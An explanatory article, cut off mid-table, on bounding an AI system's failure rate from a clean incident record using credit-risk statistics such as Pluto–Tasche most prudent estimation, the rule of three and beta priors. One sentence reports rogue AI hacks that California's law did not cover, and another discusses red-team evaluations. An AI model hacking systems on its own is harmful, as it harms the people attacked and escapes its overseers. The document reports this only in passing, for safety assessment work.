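# Bounding an AI system's failure rate from zero observed incidents, with methods from credit risk

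## Why a clean record does not mean a zero failure rate

Bounding a failure rate from zero observed incidents means working out how often a system could still fail, given a record with no failures. This problem arises when people have used an AI system for a while without trouble and a developer, customer or regulator has to say how unreliable it might be. Banks have long had the same difficulty with borrowers who almost never default. Over the past two decades, they and their supervisors have developed statistical methods for it that partly apply to AI.

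Suppose an AI assistant has handled 1,000 sessions without an incident. A *failure* is an event of a kind and severity defined in advance, whether or not anybody notices it. An *incident* is a failure that somebody detected and recorded. Each session is one *exposure unit*, or one opportunity for a failure, and a record of n exposure units with no incidents is a *clean record*. If we assume for now that every failure becomes an incident, the assistant's observed failure rate is 0/1,000, but that does not mean its true rate is zero.

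The arithmetic supports the disbelief. Write p for the *failure rate*, the probability of a failure in any one session, and suppose that one session's outcome has no bearing on another's:

Chance of n sessions without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ
With p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So an assistant that fails once in 1,000 sessions on average still has about a 37% chance of producing exactly this record. The same calculation for other failure rates gives:

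| True failure rate | Chance of 1,000 sessions without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 500 | 14% |
| 1 in 333 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |

A thousand clean sessions are strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against 1 in 10,000. The difference matters more as volume grows. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures by multiplying an estimated failure probability by the expected number of queries. If the estimate is zero, the forecast is zero at any volume, even though a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 failures in a million sessions.

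*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI agent in production with a monitor meant to catch faulty output before the user does. The monitor raised no alarm in 12 days. Over the same period, two code audits found faults before they reached a user, including stray entries in the agent's memory that would have led it to cite deleted notes. We can't estimate a failure rate from this case, because the period was short and the faults were caught early, but it shows that a system can have no recorded incidents while its code already contains faults that could cause them.

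### Best estimates and upper bounds

The calculation above uses the binomial model, which assumes that each of the n sessions fails with the same probability p and that no session's outcome affects another's. The probability of exactly k failures is then C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k sessions fail. Setting k to zero gives the probability of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ. The model can still be a good approximation when p varies between sessions. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, points out that in a large group with small probabilities, the count behaves in much the same way whether or not every member has the same probability, as long as the average is the same.

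The obvious estimate of p is the observed rate, k/n. Orth (2011), in *Default Probability Estimation in Small Samples*, describes a problem with using this estimate for credit. When the true default rate is low and the sample is small, the sample will very likely contain no defaults, and the estimate will be zero. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, for example, then according to the table 61% of records of 1,000 sessions will be clean and give an estimate of zero. The other 39% will contain at least one failure and give an estimate of 1 in 1,000 or more, at least double the true rate. These errors cancel out over many records, but that is little help to an assessor who has only one. Orth adds that underestimation becomes more likely as the true rate falls, as the sample shrinks, and as defaults become more correlated.

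Bayesian statistics avoids a zero estimate by treating p as uncertain. Before looking at the record, the assessor assigns probabilities to the possible values of p, and these form the *prior*. Bayes' theorem then reweights each value by how probable it makes the record, which gives the *posterior*. For a clean record the weight is (1 − p)ⁿ, shown in the right-hand column of the table. A rate of 1 in 100 therefore loses almost all its credibility, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 keeps most of it.

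The usual choice of prior is a *beta distribution*, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive parameters, a and b. Its height at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). It is convenient because the posterior is also a beta distribution. After k failures in n sessions, a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n − k, so a and b act roughly like counts of failures and successes that the assessor has already seen. If a and b are both 1, the curve is flat and every failure rate starts out equally credible. After 1,000 clean sessions, b has risen to 1,001 and the posterior mean is 1/1,002, or just under 0.1%. A flat prior may not be a sensible starting point, however, because its mean is a failure rate of one half.

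That posterior mean is a best estimate, a single number meant to be close to the truth on average. Orth uses it this way for default probabilities, with a beta prior and a binomial count (the beta-binomial model). With an *upper bound*, the assessor instead claims, at a stated level such as 95%, that the failure rate does not exceed a given value.

Assessors can set an upper bound in two ways. For a 95% *confidence bound*, the assessor rejects every failure rate that would have made so clean a record less than 5% likely. After 1,000 clean sessions, this rules out rates above about 0.3% (the row for 1 in 333). A 95% *credible bound* is the value with 95% of the posterior probability below it, which is also about 0.3% with the flat prior. An assessor who always sets confidence bounds in this way will be right at least 95% of the time in the long run, provided that the model holds. Only the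 credible bound supports the statement that this particular assistant's failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% probability, and only for someone who accepts the prior.

The gap between the upper confidence bound and the observed rate depends heavily on the confidence level. Tasche gives an example in which one of 1,000 borrowers defaults, an observed rate of 0.1%. The upper bound is 0.17% at the 50% level, 0.27% at 75% and 0.47% at 95%. Tasche considers the 95% bound very conservative from a practitioner's point of view and finds the other two much better suited to pricing loans. A lender setting prices wants to be about right on average, but someone vouching for an AI system is usually more worried about underestimating the failure rate, which makes a best estimate of 0.1% the wrong number to quote.

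### Why banks have the same problem

In credit, the counterpart of the failure rate is the *probability of default* (PD), the probability that a borrower fails to meet its obligations within a set period, usually a year. *Credit risk* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, distinguishes the PD from the default rate, the share of borrowers in a group that defaulted. The default rate describes what has happened to a group, whereas a PD applies to a single borrower and has to be predictive. An observed rate of 0/1,000 differs from p in the same way.

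Banks need PDs because of the capital rules. Under the Basel Committee's internal ratings-based approach, a bank with supervisory approval may use its own risk estimates to determine how much capital it must hold against a loan. The PD is one of the inputs, whether the borrower is a company, another bank or a government (a "sovereign"). A lower PD generally means less capital, so a bank that entered zero would be claiming to need almost none. The Basel Committee prevents this for companies and banks by setting a minimum PD of 0.05%, but it exempts sovereigns, and many banks have hardly any sovereign defaults to learn from.

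A *low-default portfolio* is a group of borrowers with so few defaults that the observed rate is a poor estimate of the PD. Loans to sovereigns and banks usually qualify because these borrowers seldom default. Specialised lending, where repayment depends on the income from one asset such as a power station or a ship, qualifies mainly because the loans are large and few. A portfolio can therefore be low-default without being especially safe. The European Banking Authority's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) classes sovereigns, banks, specialised lending and large corporates as low-default. Among banks that estimate all the risk inputs themselves, the median PD is 0.07% for sovereigns and 1.40% for specialised lending. Among banks that estimate the PD but take other inputs from the rulebook, about one in ten still has a sovereign PD that rounds to 0.00%.

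Banks have long been short of default data. Orth cites a 2004 survey in which 90% of UK banks reported insufficient default data for sovereigns, and 62% for borrowers that were themselves banks. Pooling data across banks helps. Global Credit Data's *PD and Default Rate Report 2026* (2026), published by a non-profit owned by more than 50 banks, covers some 70,000 banks and other financial firms from 2007 to 2024 and finds a default rate of 0.17%. If that is a yearly rate, a lender with 300 such borrowers would see no defaults in about 60% of years. The banks in the pool do not rely on the observed rates alone. For weaker, sub-investment-grade borrowers, their long-run estimates of the probability of default average 2.81%, against a realised default rate of 0.43%.

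Many banks came to use a method that Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche, then at Germany's central bank, proposed in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2004). They started from the requirement that estimates of the probability of default (PD) should err on the side of caution. A portfolio that has gone years without a default produces a naive estimate of zero, which is not cautious. Banks commonly got around this by matching their borrowers to rating agencies' grades or to an in-house scale. Pluto and Tasche accepted that such a ranking might well be correct, but saw no statistical foundation for the PDs attached to the grades. They proposed using an upper confidence bound as the estimate. For 800 borrowers and no defaults, assuming defaults are independent, the bound is 0.09% at the 50% confidence level and 0.37% at 95%.

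They conceded that such figures "might seem rather high at first sight" and left the choice of confidence level largely to expert judgment. Orth doubts that a bank would willingly price loans on bounds this wide. When Tasche revisited the method in 2011, he reported that practitioners used it widely and that it had been criticized as too conservative.

By then, the Basel Committee had responded to questions and concerns from the industry in *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005). The guidance now in force says that a simple calculation from past losses is not reliable enough to base a PD on, and it allows a bank to use the upper bound where the estimate itself is too unreliable. Some regulators have since become stricter. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS9/24* (2024) restricts banks' own models where those models cannot capture the risk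 in "a robust and prudent manner", and gives loans to central governments and central banks as an example. From 1 January 2027, banks may apply to use internal models only for certain exposures, according to the summary of the final rules in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendix to PS1/26* (2026). These restrictions matter to anyone applying the credit method to AI, because they show that a bank regulator no longer trusts banks' models with some of the sparsest data.

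### From borrowers to AI sessions

When credit risk methods are applied to an AI system, one borrower observed for one year becomes one exposure unit, a default becomes a failure, a portfolio becomes a deployment, and the probability of default (PD) becomes the failure rate. Reliability engineering could also serve as a model. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) treats the same problem in that field, where it arises with prototypes and highly reliable components. But borrowers are a useful comparison because they differ a good deal from one another while living in the same economy, much as AI sessions differ while running on the same model.

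AI has the advantage of volume. A bank with 100 sovereign borrowers needs ten years to collect 1,000 borrower-years, while a popular assistant can handle 1,000 sessions in minutes. But the Basel Committee's guidance lists a short history after entering a new market among the reasons a portfolio may show few defaults, and a newly released AI system also has a short history.

The simple calculation for 1,000 clean sessions makes three assumptions, and each is open to more doubt for AI than the tidy arithmetic suggests.

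Bounding the failure rate from zero incidents assumes that the assessor may pool the records. A bank groups borrowers by rating grade before it counts them. Similarly, the assessor of an AI system has to decide whether a session from March, with an earlier version of the model and different users, belongs in the same count as a session from today. To pool them, the assessor must judge that the order and labels of the records carry no information about which of them will fail, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

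It also assumes that failures are independent. Tasche calls this assumption unrealistic for long-run default probabilities, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. A faulty update can likewise affect every session that follows it. The stress-testing paper that multiplies failure probability by query volume makes the same assumption, and describes its formula as a first-order approximation that does not model "correlated, adaptive, or adversarial system behavior".

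Finally, it assumes that every failure is recorded. This is rarely a problem for lenders, who notice when a payment does not arrive. But a user who gets a plausible wrong answer from an AI assistant may act on it and never find out it was wrong, and the session is then logged as clean.

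## Defining the failure, the exposure and the claim

The bound of 0.3% after 1,000 sessions with no failures depends on decisions made before the calculation. The assessor must decide what counts as a failure and how serious it must be, what one unit of exposure is, which users and months the record covers, and what the claim will be about. Regulators make many of these decisions for banks, but the assessor of an AI system often has to make them alone. Changing only the unit can change the bound by a factor of several hundred.

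### What counts as a failure

Article 178 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Default of an obligor*, defines default for banks. A borrower is in default if the bank considers full payment unlikely unless the bank takes steps such as selling the collateral, or if the borrower is more than 90 days late on any material debt. The 90-day test leaves much less room for judgment than the first, so a bank may have to record a default even when it would rather not.

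Changes to the definition of default come from outside the bank. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026), the European Banking Authority has changed how banks count late payments in one kind of invoice financing, effective 19 October. It kept the rule that restructuring a debt counts as a default if the lender loses more than 1% of the debt's present value.

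AI has no equivalent, and the two best-known public databases disagree about what an incident is. Contributors submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors sort them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, under which alleged harms and near harms can count. Editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They also look for adequate evidence and a consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience.

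The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses language models to classify news stories. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "incident" as an event that led to actual harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damaged property, and a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly have led to such harm.

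Suppose a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. Atherton and McGregor treat this as near harm, so it can enter their database as an incident. Under the OECD's definition it is a hazard, not an incident, because nobody was hurt. If the robot had detected the problem and shut itself down, Atherton and McGregor would usually leave it out because a built-in safeguard had worked. Whether the robot's record shows an incident therefore depends on which definition the assessor uses.

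The databases also count failures differently from the way a bank counts defaults. A borrower either defaults during the year or does not, as the binomial model requires. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, gives a coordinated attack campaign one record however many victims it had. The OECD's monitor can count one event more than once, because it may file an article that appears more than four days after an event as a new event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD's monitor for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend.

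The assessor also has to decide how severe an event must be to count as a failure. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD proposes separate terms for more severe events, including "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster", and an assessor could set a bound for each grade. But a higher threshold makes it easier to record zero incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU AI Act and California's AI safety law, SB 53, mostly require reports only once harm has occurred. Two of the Californian thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and property damage above $1 billion. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

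Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. A developer could therefore have such an incident and still have a clean record under the statute. A bank, by contrast, counts 90 days of missed payments as a default even if the borrower later repays everything, and this early trigger gives the assessor more events to learn from.

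### One record, three exposure units

Suppose the assistant's 1,000 clean sessions all took place in one month. They came from 20 business customers with 50 sessions each, and the assistant sent ten messages per session. The assessor can count this record in at least three ways, each with its own confidence bound:

| Exposure unit | Clean units | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
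| Message | 10,000 | 0.03% (about 1 in 3,300) |
| Session | 1,000 | 0.3% (about 1 in 330) |
| Customer-month | 20 | 14% (about 1 in 7) |

The last bound is more than 400 times the first. A customer deciding whether to renew would care more about the 14% than about the message figure, which a salesperson would quote.

The three figures are consistent if every message fails independently at the same rate p. A ten-message session then has no failures with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so a 0.03% failure rate per message gives a 0.3% chance of at least one failure per session. Over a customer-month of fifty sessions, the chance is 14%. Under these assumptions, an assessor can convert any of the three figures into the others.

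If failures are not independent, a bound can be safely converted only to a larger unit. The chance that a ten-message session contains at least one bad message is at most ten times the average chance for a single message, however the failures cluster. Dividing a session bound by ten can make the message bound too low. If the assistant misreads the first instruction and this spoils all ten messages, the message rate is as high as the session rate. The message bound should then be 0.3%, ten times the figure in the first row of the table. It is better to start with units large enough that their outcomes are nearly independent, and to convert upwards from there.

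Another problem with customer-months is that customers differ in how much they use the product. At the session bound of 0.3%, a customer with 200 sessions a month would have a 45% chance of at least one failure. The 14% figure therefore applies only to customers who use the assistant about as much as the original 20 did.

The ratio of per-user to per-message rates can vary between categories of conversation within one product. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a ratio of seven to one. For emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%, or five to one. These are rates of sensitive conversations, not of failures, but using the first ratio to convert the message rate for emotional attachment into a user rate would overstate it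 by about 40%.

Some harms cannot be identified from single messages. Gomez and colleagues describe psychological harm that builds up over many interactions, none of them serious enough to count alone. A record of a million clean messages does not support a claim about such harm. For a claim of that kind, the exposure unit has to be a person followed over time.

### When nobody has counted the exposure units

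When no failures have been observed, n is the only informative number. Without it, an assessor cannot tell 0/10 from 0/10,000,000. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that this number is missing in nearly every AI domain except driverless cars, where companies log miles. In hiring, for example, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but nobody knows how many individual decisions AI shapes.

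Healthcare is Santoro's hardest case, and it has three candidate denominators:

- **Model inferences**, meaning every output the system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds.
- **AI-assisted decisions**, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Most electronic health records do not flag these, although better logging could fix that.
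- **Patient encounters** in which AI was active in any capacity. Hospitals can approximate this number most easily, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one.

Suppose a hospital records 1,000 encounters with no failures, and each encounter involves 200 inferences and five AI-assisted decisions. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% per encounter, 0.06% per decision and 0.0015% per inference. Counting inferences makes the system look safest, but that bound is probably the least trustworthy because many of the outputs could not have harmed anyone. Decisions are the most informative unit because they are the points at which AI can change treatment, but most hospitals cannot yet count them.

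Analysts who don't know how many times AI systems were used sometimes divide incidents by another count. The OECD's monitor records more incidents over time, but *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) finds that they are a stable share of all the AI-related events the monitor detects in the news. That share describes press coverage and doesn't measure the failure rate per use.

Even an accurate incident count can give a misleading rate if the exposure comes from a different population. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The paper urges caution about the comparison. The incidents came from several jurisdictions but the miles only from California, and the incidents included near misses and software anomalies that no human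 driver would report to the police.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a question format that reveals such mismatches before anyone calculates. It combines the *subject* (who or what is at risk), the *opportunity* (what exposes them to harm), the *risk event* (the harm to count) and the *timeframe* into the question "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the assistant, this might be "Among sessions with paying business customers that involve an invoice, how many end with the assistant sending money to the wrong account per calendar month?" This wording excludes sessions in which nobody mentioned an invoice.

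The paper's main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Nobody publishes the number of such conversations, so the paper estimates it from weekly user estimates and OpenAI's finding that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

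The failure estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million come from applying the shares of undesired responses that OpenAI had reported for "challenging" conversations. The implied failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%. Both rates are probably too high, because OpenAI chose difficult test conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The exposure estimate is also uncertain, because it assumes that the users of every chatbot behave like ChatGPT's.

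When no public data support even a rough estimate, Mengesha and colleagues ask experts for a plausible range. They abstain and report that the evidence is too weak for an estimate if the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if the experts cannot agree.

This rule was designed for estimating trends, where an error in either direction does damage. An upper bound on the failure rate depends only on the low end of the exposure range. Suppose a vendor knows that a hospital used its tool at least 500 times without a failure, but the total could be anything up to 200,000. Under the rule, the vendor should abstain from estimating exposure because the range is 400-fold. Yet the 500 uses alone support a bound of 0.6% per use, and further uses without a failure could only lower it. This works if the 500 comes from a log, but if it is an expert's guess, the vendor should still abstain.

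### A bound on the rate, or a forecast

The remaining choice is what to claim. A bound on the per-session failure rate p suits a regulator comparing systems. Someone about to use the assistant may prefer to know the chance of no failure in the next m sessions, which is (1 − p)ᵐ if the sessions are independent and conditions stay the same.

The table gives this chance after 1,000 clean sessions. The middle column assumes the failure rate equals its 95% upper bound. The last column averages over the posterior from a flat prior, which gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

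| Next m sessions | If the rate is at the 95% bound | Averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 99% |
| 100 | 74% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | 9% |

Although the assistant's failure rate is put below 0.3%, even the more generous calculation gives it only an even chance of getting through another 1,000 sessions without a failure. The company that runs it for everyone should therefore expect failures and plan for them, while a small customer planning ten sessions has little reason to worry.

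The forecast also depends less on the exposure unit. If the assistant gets as much use next month as it did last month, the middle column gives 5% whether the assessor counts 10,000 messages, 1,000 sessions or 20 customer-months. Anyone who doubts the choice of unit can ask for the forecast instead.

### Narrowing the definition after the fact

All these calculations assume that the assessor chose the definition of failure before looking at the record. An assessor who chooses it afterwards can define failure so that almost any record contains none.

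Suppose the assistant can fail in 20 different ways, each with a rate of 1 in 2,000 per session, so that the total failure rate is about 1%. In 1,000 sessions it will fail about ten times, in roughly eight of the 20 ways. The developer reviews the failures and finds a reason to exclude each kind, such as a badly phrased request or a fault in another company's software. This leaves 1,000 sessions with no recorded incidents, from which the usual calculation gives a bound of 0.3%. But the 12 ways of failing that have not yet shown up have a combined rate of 0.6%, twice the bound.

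The 95% bound assumes that a bad system rarely produces a clean record. But if the developer removes every kind of failure that has occurred, the record is always clean, however bad the system is.

Atherton and McGregor normally exclude routine downtime, model errors that never get beyond testing or private drafting, and incorrect chatbot answers that nobody relies on. These rules are sensible for a public archive, but a developer reviewing its own failures could easily claim that nobody relied on a wrong answer, and that claim would be hard to check.

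Raising the severity threshold after seeing the results is less of a problem, provided that the assessor fixed the severity scale in advance. If the costliest failure in 1,000 sessions lost a customer $400, the assessor can still say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of sessions cost a customer over $400. The statement misleads only if a press release or other summary omits the $400 threshold and refers simply to "failures".

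Definitions sometimes have to change, for example when a kind of harm appears that nobody had foreseen. The assessor should then apply the new definition to the whole record and publish the count under the old one beside it. The OECD has partly done this. It changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier events so that old and new counts are comparable.

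## Calculating the bound when failures are independent

Once the assessor has defined a failure, the exposure unit and the claim, the bound depends on only two numbers, the number of units without an incident (n) and the confidence level (γ, gamma). The calculations in this section assume that units fail independently at one shared rate p and that every failure becomes an incident. Where these assumptions don't hold for AI records, the true failure rate can be well above the calculated bound.

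### The zero-failure bound

The chance of n clean units is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% confidence bound is the failure rate at which that chance is exactly 5%. For any level γ:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − γ
p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n)

For the assistant with 1,000 clean sessions, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or 0.299%. Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, works through the same steps for borrowers and notes that an expert must choose γ, which the data do not supply, before solving the equation for p.

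There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(1 − γ). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is roughly −ln(1 − γ)/n. At the 95% level, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, and the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Other levels have their own numerators:

| Confidence level | Approximate bound | Bound after 1,000 clean sessions |
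|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69/n | 0.07% |
| 75% | 1.39/n | 0.14% |
| 90% | 2.30/n | 0.23% |
| 95% | 3.00/n | 0.30% |
| 99% | 4.61/n | 0.46% |
| 99.9% | 6.91/n | 0.69% |

The rule of three is inaccurate for very small records. After ten clean units it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. After 30 it gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%, and beyond that the difference hardly matters. The rule always overestimates the bound, so it never makes a system look safer than the exact formula does.

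Doctors were using the rule of three long before anyone applied it to AI. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an older example about a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate, which is 12 times the standard agent's known rate. If the two agents were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Lowering the bound to the standard agent's rate would require about 2,000 patients without a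 reaction.

The same arithmetic applies to AI safety tests, in which evaluators send a model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the bound on a model's failure rate if it gave no harmful answers. The bound would be 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, for AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 such prompts, and 0.14% for the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 items. Because laboratories already have the numbers they need, Kaur wants them to publish these bounds instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output.

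### Ranked groups and "most prudent estimation"

The basic formula gives the same bound to every system with the same n. Banks usually have more information, because they sort borrowers into rating grades by creditworthiness. Pluto and Tasche designed their method to use this ranking even when no borrower in any grade has defaulted.

Pluto and Tasche's example has 100 borrowers in grade A (the safest), 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C. If the bank treated each grade separately, grade A would get the highest bound because it has the fewest borrowers. Pluto and Tasche avoid this by assuming the ranking is correct, so that A's probability of default (PD) is no higher than B's, and B's is no higher than C's. They then take the highest PD for each grade that is consistent with this ordering and the default record, and call the approach "most prudent estimation".

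For grade A, the worst case is that all three grades are equally risky, so the bank can count all 800 borrowers as evidence about A. For B, the worst case is that B is as risky as C, so the bank can count the 700 borrowers in B and C. No grade is riskier than C, so the bank can count only the 300 borrowers in C itself.

| Grade | Borrowers | Borrowers counted | 90% bound | 90% bound from the grade alone |
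|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 0.29% | 2.28% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.76% | 0.76% |

The bound for A is still valid if B and C are riskier than A, because a portfolio with no defaults is then even less likely than it would be if all 800 borrowers had A's PD. So if the bank can reject a value of A's PD when it assumes the grades are equally risky, it can also reject that value for any PDs of B and C that respect the ranking.

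Defaults in riskier grades raise the bounds for safer ones. When Pluto and Tasche change the example so that two borrowers in B and one in C default, the 90% bound for A rises from 0.29% to 0.83%, although nobody in A has defaulted. The method can also give a riskier grade a lower bound than a safer one. If all three defaults were in B, B's bound would be 0.95% and C's would be only 0.76%. In such cases, Pluto and Tasche suggest adding imaginary defaults to C until the bounds are in the right order, but only if the bank has made sure that the ranking is correct.

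Some banks may find these three bounds too high, since their average, weighted by number of borrowers, is 0.49%, while the bound for the whole portfolio is 0.29%. Pluto and Tasche therefore propose scaling them down until their average matches the portfolio's bound, which gives about 0.17%, 0.2% and 0.45%. With no defaults, this has the same effect as lowering the confidence level from 90% to about 74%. An assessor who uses the scaled bounds should state the lower confidence level.

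### Ranking the uses of an AI system

An assessor can apply the same method to an AI system whose uses differ in risk. Suppose the assistant drafted letters in 200 of its 1,000 clean sessions, answered questions about invoices in 500 and prepared payments in 300. If the assessor assumes that drafting is the least likely to fail and payments the most, the 95% bounds are 0.30% for drafting (from all 1,000 sessions), 0.37% for invoice questions (from 800) and 0.99% for payments (from 300). Without the assumed ranking, the bound for drafting would be 1.5%, about five times as high.

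If the ranking is wrong, the bounds for the supposedly safer uses can be far too low. Suppose drafting actually fails in 0.5% of sessions and the other two uses never fail. There is then a 37% chance that none of the 200 drafting sessions will fail, in which case the assessor will wrongly conclude with 95% confidence that drafting fails in less than 0.3% of sessions. The chance of such an error should be at most 5%.

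The bound for payments doesn't depend on the ranking, because it uses only payment sessions. The bound of 0.3% also holds for the average failure rate over all 1,000 sessions. For a given average, zero failures are most likely when every session has the same failure rate, so differences between uses only make the bound more conservative. But if customers start using the assistant mostly for letters, the bound on the old average won't apply to the new mix of uses.

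People often rank AI uses by how much harm a failure would do, but the method needs a ranking by failure rate, so an assessor can easily adopt a wrong ranking. Preparing a payment is more serious than drafting a letter, but the assistant may get payments wrong less often, for instance because they follow a fixed format. A record without failures cannot show that the ranking is wrong. Even for records with some defaults, Pluto and Tasche leave open when an unexpected pattern is evidence that the grades are in the wrong order. An assessor without independent evidence for the ranking, such as test results for each use, should report the separate bounds of 1.5%, 0.60% and 0.99%.

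Even when the ranking is right, the method gives little information about how much riskier one grade is than another. Tasche later observed that its estimates depend only on the sizes of the groups, so different grades can get almost the same PD. In the banking example, A's 0.29% and B's 0.33% differ only because the bank counts 100 fewer borrowers for B. Tasche points to other methods that can separate the grades better, but they require an estimate of how well the rating system distinguishes good borrowers from bad.

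### The same bound from a prior

Bayesian statistics leads to nearly the same number by another route. Multiplying a beta prior by the probability of a clean record, (1 − p)ⁿ, adds n to b and leaves a unchanged:

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ = pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹

If a is 1, the posterior probability that the failure rate lies below some value u is 1 − (1 − u)ᵇ⁺ⁿ. Setting this equal to γ gives the credible bound:

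u = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/(b + n))

This is the confidence bound with b + n in place of n. Under the uniform prior, b is 1, so the credible bound after 1,000 clean sessions equals the confidence bound after 1,001. If b is 0, the two bounds are identical.

Building on a comment by another credit researcher, Douglas Dwyer, Tasche proved that this also holds for records with defaults. A prior with density 1/(1 − p), the beta formula with a = 1 and b = 0, makes the Bayesian credible bound equal to the classical confidence bound at every level. After k defaults among n borrowers, both bounds are the same quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. This requires only that at least one borrower did not default.

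This prior's density rises so steeply as p approaches 1 that the area under the curve is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution. Statisticians call such priors improper and use them when the posterior is still a proper distribution, as it is here. Tasche calls this one "conservative" because it gives more weight to high failure rates, but in practice the assessor needs only one more clean session than with the uniform prior to reach the same bound.

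The theorem shows that an assessor with Tasche's prior can read a 95% confidence bound of 0.3% as a 95% probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 0.3%. This reading is very nearly correct for an assessor with a uniform prior. An assessor who considers both priors too pessimistic would get a lower credible bound.

### The posterior mean and the next session

The posterior mean gives a best estimate of the failure rate. After n clean units, it is 1/(n + 1) under Tasche's prior and 1/(n + 2) under the uniform prior. With k failures, the numerator is k + 1. For the assistant, both means are just under 0.1%, which is about a third of the 95% bound and roughly equal to the 63% bound. Tasche found that the means also fell between the 50% and 75% bounds in examples with one default, and suggested using them so that a bank would not have to choose a confidence level.

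Winkler and colleagues explain that the mean is the probability that the next case will be a failure, which makes it the right figure for some later calculations. They became interested in the problem when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening program that had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. The doctors needed the probability that she was really ill, which depended on how often the test gave false positives.

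The rule of three puts the false-positive rate below 3/13,000. If the rate is set at that upper bound and the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, Bayes' theorem gives a probability below 2% that a baby who tests positive is ill. The preferred prior, based on expert advice with a = 1 and b = 999, gave a posterior mean of 1/14,000 for the false-positive rate and a 5.3% probability of illness. The upper bound looks cautious, but it made illness seem about a third as likely as the preferred prior did. The same calculation applies when an AI system's monitor, with no known false alarms, raises its first alarm. Using the upper bound on the monitor's false-alarm rate would make the alarm too easy to dismiss.

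### How three priors compare

The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice for assessors who want to claim little knowledge in advance. It sets both a and b to ½, which produces a U-shaped curve with peaks at 0 and 1. The table gives the 95% bounds in failures per million sessions:

| Clean sessions | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Tasche's prior (same as the confidence bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
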